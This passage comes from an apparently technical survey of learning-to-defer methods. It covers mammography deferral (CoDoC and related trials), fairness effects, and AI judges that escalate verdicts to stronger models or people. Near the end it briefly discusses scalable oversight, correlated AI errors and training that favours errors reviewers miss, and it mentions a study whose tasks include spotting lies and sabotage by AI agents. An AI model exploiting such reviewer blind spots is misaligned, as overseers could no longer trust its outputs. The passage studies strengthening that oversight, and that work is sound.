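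CoDoC aims for high sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and high specificity, which means few false alarms. Let $\lambda$ now be the weight on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity. If the diagnostic model flags every score of at least $\theta$, the gain from deferring patients with score $z$ is

$$\lambda f_1(z)\big(s_1(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge\theta\}\big)+(1-\lambda)f_0(z)\big(s_0(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z<\theta\}\big).$$

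Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of scores among patients with and without the disease, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the clinicians' chances of being right about each group at a given score. CoDoC defers when the gain is positive. It estimates these functions from past cases and smooths them, because few patients have the disease. The British training set, for example, had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. Without smoothing, many different ranges of scores would fit such data equally well.

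Unlike a rule based on $\alpha(x)$, this one treats two films with the same score alike, even if the radiologist is much better at reading one of them.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table gives percentages.

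| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| CoDoC with the first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with the first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |

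When deferred cases went to double reading, CoDoC saved 1.4 human readings per woman, or about two thirds of the workload. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading alone, but the rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% implies a reduction of about 20%.

They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 0.15 human readings per woman. Whether it was more accurate depends on how errors are counted, because its specificity was 0.4 points higher but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which would mean about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. Their statistical test allowed a drop of up to 5 points.

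In one of two American datasets, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. That test set had only about 30 cancers. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial models. With the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have improved results significantly.

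Google DeepMind (2023) called all this a "hypothetical medical setting" because no clinician in the study received a case from CoDoC. Two later studies followed real patients through a new workflow. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, an AI system cleared low-risk examinations without a human reading them. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this removed about two thirds of examinations from the radiologists' work. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a 63.6% reduction in workload and describes the study as a paired noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the standard one on the same patients.

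A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The difference, about 82 cancers against 93, could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is the trial's formal one, that AI support was not inferior to double reading. The trial's first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that at least one radiologist still has to read every examination.

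The Spanish study is the closer of the two to deferral as defined here, since its classifier decides some cases alone. Both workflows route cases by the AI system's risk assessment. The studies show that this kind of routing can work in a clinic, but they don't test whether modelling the radiologist's accuracy would improve it.

### How people respond to a deferred case

Training a system on recorded answers relies on people answering a deferred case as they would have answered it otherwise. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Each of 198 participants looked at 80 photographs that a model had deferred and judged whether an animal was present. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, and varied what participants saw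 next to each one.

| Message | Accuracy of the participants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |

Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. If a system defers 30% of its cases, a 3.5-point gain on them would raise overall accuracy by about one point, which is as large as many of the differences between loss functions in the 2023 benchmark.

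For other photographs, participants saw the model's prediction, with or without the deferral message. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points where the model was right and fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The harm was larger because people already tended to agree with the model's correct answers, which left less room for improvement. Participants followed the model more often when they were unsure.

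The experiment also shows that an expert's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. In the data used to design the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of photographs. A designer who expected the same accuracy on deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated how well the participants did, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the participants were different people looking at an unusually hard selection.

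Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every task or with every kind of expert. Two wildlife specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the effect of the predictions was somewhat different. A hospital, for example, would have to run its own test with radiologists.

### Estimating the effect of deferral

Once a system is running, the hospital may want to know what deferral changes. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask how accurate the answers to the deferred cases would have been without it. If the hospital can still run the classifier on those cases, the average effect is

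$$\tau=\Pr(m=y\mid r(x)=1)-\Pr(h(x)=y\mid r(x)=1).$$

The system's gain over the classifier alone equals $\tau$ times the share of deferred cases. For example, if the system defers 10% of films and is 2 points more accurate than the classifier, deferral improves accuracy on the deferred films by 20 points.

Palomba and colleagues estimated $\tau$ for seven deferral methods, using recorded answers. For the most accurate method on CIFAR-10H, $\tau$ was 26.5 points when the system deferred 10% of the images and 1.9 points when it deferred all of them. Multiplying by the share deferred gives gains in overall accuracy of about 2.7 and 1.9 points, so deferring a well-chosen 10% raised accuracy more than deferring every image. On a set of galaxy photographs, deferring more than 30% of the images lowered accuracy, and the apparent gains from deferring 10% or 20% could have been due to chance.

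When the classifier's answers on the deferred cases are unknown, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. Suppose the radiologist is right on 84% of films just above the threshold, and the classifier is right on 79% of those just below it. If the accuracy of each would change only gradually with the deferral score, deferring films near the threshold improves accuracy by about 5 points, and the hospital should defer more films.

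This second design also applies to a hospital where doctors used to decide every case and a model now decides some of them. But it needs many cases near the threshold. On the real datasets, most estimates were not statistically significant.

In a running system, the answers to deferred cases reflect how people respond to a handoff, so either design's estimate would include that response. Both designs assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the accuracy of another decision. That assumption fails if a longer list of films tires the radiologist.

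### Who benefits from deferral

An average effect can hide differences between groups. On X-rays with airspace opacity, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points on the deferred X-rays. For female patients, the estimates were smaller and not significantly different from zero. They conclude that deferral benefits men but not women, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because an effect that isn't significant may still exist. They would need to test the difference between the two effects.

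Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the classifier or the expert. In their experiment on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag used a language model to predict which tweets were in African-American English. They then compared the false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets flagged as hateful or offensive, between those tweets and the rest. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, and 0.449 when the two worked together under the compare-confidence method.

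This can happen if the fair expert sees mostly one group's difficult tweets. Imagine that the classifier wrongly flags 46 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 23 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 0.23. If it is confident about the 46 and unsure about the 23, the system defers only the 23. The expert clears all but two of them, and the gap grows to 0.44. Accuracy improves and the first group is no worse off, but only the second group benefits.

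The softmax surrogate didn't reduce the gap significantly compared with compare-confidence. Another simulated expert was less accurate on tweets outside African-American English and had a gap of 0.084. This expert was less fair than the previous one, but the compare-confidence system that used it was fairer, with a gap of 0.151. No real moderators took part, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown. A platform can check for the effect by measuring the whole system's false positives in each group, since testing the classifier and the moderators separately would not reveal it.

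## When an AI judge should escalate

An AI judge is a model that gives verdicts on the outputs of other models. A developer might show it a prompt and two answers, ask which is better, and use thousands of such verdicts to compare models or train one. The judge makes mistakes, so the developer may want it to escalate some cases, that is, pass them to a stronger model or a person. This is a deferral problem, and each part of the hospital example has a counterpart here.

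| | Hospital | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Case $x$ | A film | The prompt and both answers, in the order shown |
| Label $y$ | Pneumonia or not | Which answer is better |
| Classifier $h$ | The X-ray model | The judge |
| Experts | Radiologists | A stronger model and a person |
| Fee $\beta_j$ | Price of one reading, in errors | Price of one escalation, in wrong verdicts |

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI rater checks facts and passes the cases it is least confident about to people. The paper describes this method as a practical form of learning to defer. Its extension to pairwise verdicts with two kinds of expert is an inference from the theory.

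To set the fee, the developer has to compare the price of an escalation with the harm from a wrong verdict. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) does this for a model that hands a task to a stronger one. If an escalation costs $\gamma$ and a wrong final answer does $L$ of harm, the fee is $\gamma/L$. Suppose a wrong verdict does \$5 of harm, a call to the stronger model costs 5 cents and a person's review costs 40 cents. The fee is then 0.01 for the call and 0.08 for the review, so a hundred reviews must prevent more than eight wrong verdicts to be worthwhile.

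For a finished judge, the optimal rule escalates when the highest $\alpha_j(x)-\beta_j$ exceeds $a(x)$, the judge's own chance of being right. The judge is cheap to run and usually runs first, so the deferral rule can also use its verdict and stated confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, each language-model judge gives a probability for every allowed verdict, and the highest of these is its confidence.

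That confidence is only an estimate of $a(x)$, and sometimes a poor one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also showed the judges every pair of answers in reverse order. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times is right exactly once, so its average accuracy on that pair is 50%, however confident it is. Reversing the order requires a second call, and the developer should count its price.

### Two cases that a confidence threshold gets wrong

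A simple policy is to escalate whenever the judge's confidence is below a threshold such as 0.7. Suppose the judge's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and consider two kinds of case. In case A, the judge compares two poems of similar quality. In case B, it compares two solutions to a mathematics problem, one of which contains a subtle error. The table gives each decider's chance of being right, with the value after the fee in brackets.

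| | Judge | Stronger model | Person | Optimal rule | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.55 | 0.55 (0.54) | 0.52 (0.44) | Judge keeps the verdict | Person |
| Case B | 0.85 | 0.93 (0.92) | 0.97 (0.89) | Stronger model | Judge keeps the verdict |

The threshold gets both cases wrong. It escalates the poems because the judge is unsure, although nobody else would do better, and keeps the mathematics because the judge is fairly sure, although escalating would prevent about half of the errors for a small fee. Over 100 cases of each kind, the total loss from errors and fees is 53 under the optimal rule and 71 under the threshold, which is worse than the 60 from never escalating.

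A different threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold high enough to escalate case B also escalates case A. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* gives a condition under which a threshold works at every deferral rate. Ranking the cases by the first model's chance of being right must give the same order as ranking them by its lead over the second model. Here the judge is less likely to be right in case A than in case B, but its lead over each expert is larger in case A. According to the paper, this problem can arise when the second model is a specialist or when labels are noisy. The poems resemble the noisy-label case, since a better model can't predict them much better.

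Shaikh's rule is also a threshold once the first model has finished its answer. The judge escalates when that model's estimated chance of success is below $q-\gamma/L$, where $q$ is the stronger model's accuracy. The derivation assumes that $q$ doesn't depend on the evidence about the first model's success. If the developer used the stronger model's accuracy in case B, 0.93, for every case, the threshold would be 0.92, and the judge would also escalate the poems and pay fees for no benefit.

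Shaikh proves that the excess loss of such a rule depends on how well calibrated the estimated chance of success is, and identifies confident mistakes as the main danger. If the judge in case B reported a confidence of 0.95, it would keep the verdict, and the loss on those cases would be 0.15 instead of 0.08. A developer can therefore gain more from checking the judge's confidence against past verdicts than from refining the threshold.

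### What counts as the right verdict

The accuracies in the table are meaningful only if each case has a correct verdict. A biopsy or the patient's later history may establish the correct verdict on an X-ray. When the task is to compare two answers to a prompt, the developer has to decide what makes a verdict correct, and this choice can change who should give the verdict.

Suppose first that the person's own verdict defines the label. This makes sense if the question is which answer a particular user prefers, and *Human-AI Complementarity* likewise treats human preferences as cases where people are more accurate by definition. The expert accuracy $\alpha(x)$ is then 1 on every case. With the person as the only expert, the optimal rule becomes

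$$\text{escalate when}\quad a(x)<1-\beta,$$

which is a plain confidence threshold. With a fee of 0.08, the judge escalates whenever it is less than 92% sure of what the person would say. This follows directly from the optimal rule, and Shaikh's threshold gives the same result as $q$ approaches 1.

The judge's accuracy also changes, because $a(x)$ is now the probability that the judge agrees with this person. If everyone in the table makes mistakes independently, the judge agrees with the person on about 50% of the poems and 83% of the mathematics cases, and the stronger model agrees on 50% and 90%. After the fees, the person has the highest value for both poems and mathematics, at 0.92, so both verdicts now go to the person, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

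A paid annotator usually stands in for many users, so the correct verdict is often better defined by consensus. A single annotator can then be wrong, and the developer has to estimate how often. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study with 288 participants, two people agreed only 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority vote 72% of the time. If people choose independently between two options, 56% agreement means that a random person matches the majority of a large group at most about 67% of the time. By this rough estimate, replacing the judge's verdicts with one person's would have lowered accuracy on average, even if that person worked for free.

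The judge in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) matched a panel's majority on 80% of 50 cases, but an individual panel member's vote only 66% of the time. Its measured agreement with the panel therefore depends on how agreement is defined.

The label can also come from a later check, such as running a program's tests, verifying a proof by computer, or paying careful raters to research a claim. Judged against such a label, people can be wrong too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the majority verdict of ordinary raters disagreed with the careful raters' label on 29% of the cases where the AI rater was least confident. A threshold of $1-\beta$ would treat the ordinary raters as infallible and escalate too often.

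When several verdicts are acceptable, whether an AI judge should escalate depends on how the developer defines the correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that developers often combine human ratings into a single "gold" label even when raters disagree for good reasons. Suppose half of all users prefer a short answer and half prefer a detailed one. If the label is one particular user's preference, the judge should ask that user. If the label is the vote of a randomly chosen user, nobody can predict it with better than 50% accuracy, so the judge should decide by itself. If either choice counts as correct, the judge can't be wrong, so it has no reason to escalate. The developer therefore has to choose a definition before measuring accuracy.

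### Truth when no available expert is reliable

Some claims are hard to judge even for experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, 120 with a planted error and 23 that they had confirmed were supported by a source. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly.

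A developer can use known-answer cases to measure an expert's accuracy without trusting any expert, but the result depends on the mix of cases. Calling every one of these claims unsupported would have scored 84%. If the specialists accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught about 53% of the planted errors. Only 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported, so accepting every supported claim and catching 53% of the unsupported ones would give an accuracy of about 87% there. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, then weight the two figures by how common each kind of answer is among the judge's real cases. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

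Huang and colleagues also let the labels change. When an AI verifier disagrees with the current label, it submits evidence, and an expert decides whether that evidence is stronger than the existing justification. After three rounds of these audits, accuracy on the known-answer claims had risen to 90.9%. Labels audited this way could serve as the ground truth for a judge. However, Huang and colleagues recognise that updates can tune the labels to the verifier's style, and they plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. We can infer a risk for deferral rules: if the verifier is also the stronger model to which the judge escalates, the labels may drift towards its judgements and make it look too accurate.

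Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest two other ways to get true labels for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is to use tasks that are hard for a layperson but easy for a specialist, so that the layperson can play the expert in the deferral system while the specialist supplies the true label. The other is to use finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, so the answer is known but the model can't have memorised it. Both kinds of task are stand-ins, so a deferral rule that works on them may still fail on questions that no specialist can settle.

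If the judge chooses among more than two answers, an expert who can't find the best one may still be able to rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial labels to estimate a model's accuracy without any correct answers. Suppose there are $K$ options and the expert rules out one of the $K-1$ wrong ones at random. A wrong verdict then matches the ruled-out option with probability $1/(K-1)$, and a correct one never does, so

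$$\text{accuracy}=1-(K-1)\Pr(\text{verdict}=\text{ruled-out option}).$$

With four options and a match on 10% of cases, the judge is right 70% of the time. This method can't help with a pairwise verdict, because ruling out one answer is the same as choosing the other.

### Which guarantees carry over

Developers usually use the judge as it is, so the results on two-stage learning apply. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) devotes a chapter to this setting. When there is only one expert, the 2025 guarantees of Mao and colleagues apply.

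They don't when both a stronger model and a person are available, because they assume that at most one decider is right on any case, but in case B all three are right at least 75% of the time. The two-stage loss from 2023 is still Bayes-consistent there, though a small deferral model may not reach the best rule.

#### Complete records

Training requires the judge's verdict, each expert's verdict and the true label for the same case, but ordinary logs rarely contain all three. They include a person's verdict only on escalated cases, and often have no separate true label. If the developer treats the person's verdict as the true label, the person appears to make no mistakes, and the trained rule approaches the $1-\beta$ threshold whether or not that threshold is appropriate.

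The developer can instead collect a small audit set. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) do this for a pool of fixed judges in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*. They use one part of the labelled cases to fit their estimates, another to choose which judges to call, and a third to report the results. They also require a routing rule to use only information available before the call. A human label may show afterwards that a safety judge is useful on unsafe answers, but the rule won't have that label for a new case, so it needs a substitute, such as a lightweight classifier's output.

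An audit set can be small if the accuracies are far apart. Suppose that, out of 100 cases like case B, the stronger model corrects nine of the judge's errors and changes one correct verdict to a wrong one. About 80 cases are enough to put the gain two standard errors above the fee. Deciding between the stronger model and the person takes about 420 cases if their errors are independent, because their values after fees differ by only 0.03. The audit set should include a random sample of verdicts that the judge kept, because without them it contains no evidence about the judge's confident mistakes.

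*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes one option that needs no true labels. The developer runs the stronger model on past cases and trains a small model to predict the stronger model's confidence from $x$. For a new case, the rule escalates if the predicted confidence exceeds the judge's by more than the fee. If the stronger model is overconfident, the rule will escalate too often.

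#### Shared errors

A stronger model is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. In case B, the judge is wrong on 15 of 100 cases. Suppose the stronger model again gets one of the judge's correct cases wrong, but now repeats 12 of the judge's errors instead of 6. It is then right on 87 cases instead of 93, and its value after the fee falls from 0.92 to 0.86. The person's value is 0.89, so the case should now go to the person.

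Such overlap seems to be common. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 96–97% of another judge's confident but wrong verdicts. Some of those verdicts could be right and the labels wrong. But if the overlap were as large in case B, the stronger model would correct fewer than one error per hundred cases, and even a fee of 0.01 would be too high. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make correlated mistakes for several reasons, including shared weights and training data.

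The best model to escalate to may therefore be one from a different family rather than a larger one. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger model helped. Zhu and colleagues measure a judge's value by how much it improves the prediction of the true label once the other judges' outputs are known, so a copy of another judge adds nothing. They combine the judges' outputs and can therefore always ignore a poor judge, whereas escalating to a poor expert can do harm.

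#### When the judged models change

Estimates of $a(x)$ and $\alpha_j(x)$ are based on particular models' answers. If a new model only changes how often each kind of case occurs, the optimal rule stays the same, because it decides each case separately. With more mathematics and fewer poems, for example, the judge would escalate more often. The rule becomes outdated if similar-looking cases become harder to judge, for instance because the new model's wrong solutions are more convincing. The methods for tracking a tired radiologist don't solve this alone, because they assume the task stays the same.

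The danger is greater if the verdicts also train the model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. By the same reasoning, training on the verdicts of a judge and its experts should favour wrong answers that they all accept. The judge and the experts would then be less accurate on the answers the trained model gives, while the judge's confidence could stay high. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap between an AI system and its overseer widens, which is another reason the experts' accuracy may fall. A developer would therefore need a new audit set for each new model, with true labels from a source not used to train that model.

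## Experiments on AI judges that hand over verdicts

In most experiments with AI judges that can escalate cases, the judge hands over a case when its confidence falls below a threshold. This is the simplest kind of rule, and it ignores how likely the expert is to be right on that case. A few studies learn more elaborate rules, and some use people as the experts.

### A guarantee for the verdicts that judges keep

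In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge compared two answers to the same prompt. If its confidence was below a threshold, the next judge took over, and if GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. A verdict counted as correct if it matched human preference, which was the majority view of several annotators for a set of summaries and one person's choice for ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

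The developer picks a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method looks for thresholds that satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{verdict matches the human label}\mid\text{a judge accepts the case})\ge 0.85 .$$

The thresholds come from 500 labelled cases, and an unlucky sample could produce bad ones. The guarantee is that this happens at most 10% of the time. For a single judge, the method works as follows:

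1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Among the labelled cases above the threshold, count the verdicts that disagree with the human label.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate.
4. If the limit is at most 15%, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise, go back to the last threshold that passed.

For example, if 200 labelled cases are above the threshold, the threshold passes with 23 disagreements but fails with 24. The measured disagreement rate therefore has to be no more than 11.5%, well below 15%, to allow for sampling error.

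On ChatArena, the system met the 85% agreement target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair alone, it agreed with people 78% of the time. A simpler method, which required only that the measured disagreement be below 15%, met the target in 54% of splits with GPT-4 as the judge.

To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times with different sets of example verdicts and averaged the resulting probabilities. They call this "simulated annotators" because each set can come from a different person. For GPT-4 on one dataset, the method cut the expected calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. But examples with random labels cut it to 11.3%, so most of the improvement probably came from averaging over several prompts, not from imitating particular people.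 On ChatArena, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost.

The guarantee covers only the average over accepted verdicts and doesn't specify who should decide the rest. In a separate test on ChatArena, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts per pair. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system accepted, but only 81.5% on pairs it declined. The cases a developer would hand to a person are therefore the ones on which a single person is less reliable. The rule can't account for this because it models only the judges' confidence.

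### Escalating to a stronger model

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a confidence threshold with newer models. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about \$12 for the expert in this study, GPT-6 Astra. JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders. The system averages the probabilities and hands the case to GPT-6 Astra if the higher average is below 0.9. The correct verdicts come from the benchmarks' own labels.

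Before the main test, the researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose the threshold that escalated the fewest pairs while keeping accuracy within two points of GPT-6's. GPT-6's accuracy therefore affects the threshold, but the rule uses only JEV's confidence for each new pair.

The table gives percentages. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench has harder questions with objectively correct answers.

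| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | JEV with escalation | Escalated | Fees, relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 24.8 | 27 |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 64.8 | 67 |
| Live test (570) | 76.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 74.2 | 76 |

The live test used two new sets of questions, each with its own threshold based on 100 labelled pairs. This time, the researchers used a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy instead of the measured change, which led to stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved a quarter of GPT-6's fees.

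Small labelled samples can produce bad thresholds. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the expert, the original procedure chose a threshold of 0.7, and the system scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench. JEV can also be wrong at high confidence when the worse answer is written more elaborately. On such pairs, 7.9% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

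#### When the stronger model makes the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports less encouraging results for JEV on a different task. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against individual criteria, and human raters provided the correct ratings. The experts were three fast, cheap language models. On JEV's most confident errors, 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the expected share would have been 50.3%.

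Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the criterion. In 72 cases several people had rated the text, and they disagreed with one another in 62 of them. A second model of JEV's type also shared many of its confident errors with the language models, though a smaller share than JEV did (86.5%, against an expected 47.9%).

The researchers then calculated how well escalation by a confidence threshold would have worked. Even when they chose the threshold on the test cases, escalation gained at most 2.0 points over the best single judge. When they chose it on separate cases, escalation did worse than the best single judge on six of nine datasets. Using more expensive models as experts made little difference. On seven datasets, however, escalation could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

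The two studies agree more than they seem to, because the gains in *JEV-as-a-Judge* were also mostly in cost. Overall accuracy there was only 0.9 points above GPT-6's. But GPT-6 corrected most of JEV's mistakes on JudgeBench (60 of 75 in the full set of 350 pairs), where a judge can work out the right verdict by solving the problem. The human ratings may instead depend on habits that the written criteria don't mention, such as how generous the raters were, which a stronger model can't deduce. On the essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while JEV and the language models put at most about 4% there.

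### Predicting the judge's errors

A learned rule can combine several signs that a judge may be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. The judges were language models such as GPT-4o mini, and the correct decisions came from two labelled datasets, one of texts and one of short videos. Along with its decision, the judge could output a flag for missing evidence or for a case the moderation policy didn't cover. A small second model used these flags, the judge's answer probabilities and its stated confidence to predict whether the decision was right. If the predicted chance of a correct decision was too low, the system sent the case to a human reviewer.

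No reviewer took part. The cost calculation assumes that a review corrects every error, so the rule models only the judge. A review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error.

For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the learned rule escalated 148 decisions, compared with 331 for the best rule that used a single confidence measure. The reported cost fell from \$132 to \$38. However, the formula behind these figures counts the benefit of catching an error twice. If $c_{\text{mis}}$ is the cost of an undetected error and $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of a review, the formula is

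$$c_{\text{mis}}\cdot\text{missed errors}+(c_{\text{rev}}-c_{\text{mis}})\cdot\text{caught errors}+c_{\text{rev}}\cdot\text{needless reviews}.$$

A caught error already lowers the first term, because it is no longer a missed error. The second term then subtracts $c_{\text{mis}}$ again.

We can correct this using the reported accuracy scores, which imply that the learned rule caught 105 of the judge's 150 errors. If each undetected error counts as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of 0.64, trusting every decision gives a total loss of 150. The learned rule gives 140, made up of 45 for the missed errors and about 95 for its 148 reviews. The best single-measure rule gives about 245, far more than never escalating. The learned rule is therefore much better than the single-measure rule, but its loss is only about 7% lower than that of trusting the judge every time. Even that reduction would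 disappear if reviewers got more than about 7% of the escalated cases wrong. A threshold tuned to the corrected loss might do better.

The learned rule was less consistent on the videos. Its reported cost was clearly lower than that of the single-measure rules for four of the nine judges, and about the same for the other five.

### Learning which judge to add

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the experts are other AI judges and automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. Their method starts with no judges and repeatedly adds the one that most improves predictions of the correct label on labelled cases, until adding another would reduce the mean squared error by less than 0.005. It then repeats the process within groups of cases, so it can call a specialist judge only in the groups where that judge helps.

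This comes closer to modelling the expert's skill than a confidence threshold does. But it does so for whole groups, so it gives two cases in the same group the same judges even if one is much harder. The table compares the method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two simpler options.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Learned selection | Average calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
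| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 68.2 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 3.5 |
| Detecting unsafe replies (JailbreakBench) | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot preferences (Arena100K) | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 1.7 |

The largest gain was on LLMBar, where the groups were parts of the benchmark, such as ordinary pairs and several kinds of pairs designed to mislead a judge. The system had access to each pair's group. A developer judging new outputs would have to predict whether a pair was misleading, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

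Zhu and colleagues also tested a system that called another judge only when the previous ones were unsure. On LLMBar, its mean squared error was 0.211, compared with 0.188 for the learned selection, but it made about one fewer call per case. On MATH-500, it had a slightly lower error than the learned selection at about the same cost. Modelling each judge's strengths seems worthwhile only where those strengths differ in ways the groups capture.

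### Splitting fact-checks between AI and people

*Human-AI Complementarity* found that escalating cases to people improved accuracy. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. The AI judge searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. The experts were online workers, whose verdicts the researchers combined by majority vote. More careful raters supplied the correct labels.

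The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. When the workers decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. The rule for handing over a sentence uses only the AI's confidence. The researchers picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences may be a little smaller.

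The human verdicts were also expensive. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, so the 280 sentences required roughly 1,500 ratings to prevent about 30 errors. By this estimate, escalation is worthwhile only if preventing one wrong verdict is worth the price of about 50 ratings.

The researchers then showed workers the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its verdict. With this help, the majority was right on 84.5% of the escalated sentences, and the whole system's accuracy was 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since many workers had done the task before. In a comparison run at the same time, evidence raised individual workers' accuracy only from 69.3% to 73.3%.

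In a later round, the workers had become more accurate, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer's estimates of $\alpha(x)$ from the first round would have been outdated by then.

### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The eight datasets covered tasks such as detecting lies, spotting sabotage by AI agents and checking facts, with reference labels as the correct answers. The AI judges were Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and the human answer was usually the most common one among three raters.

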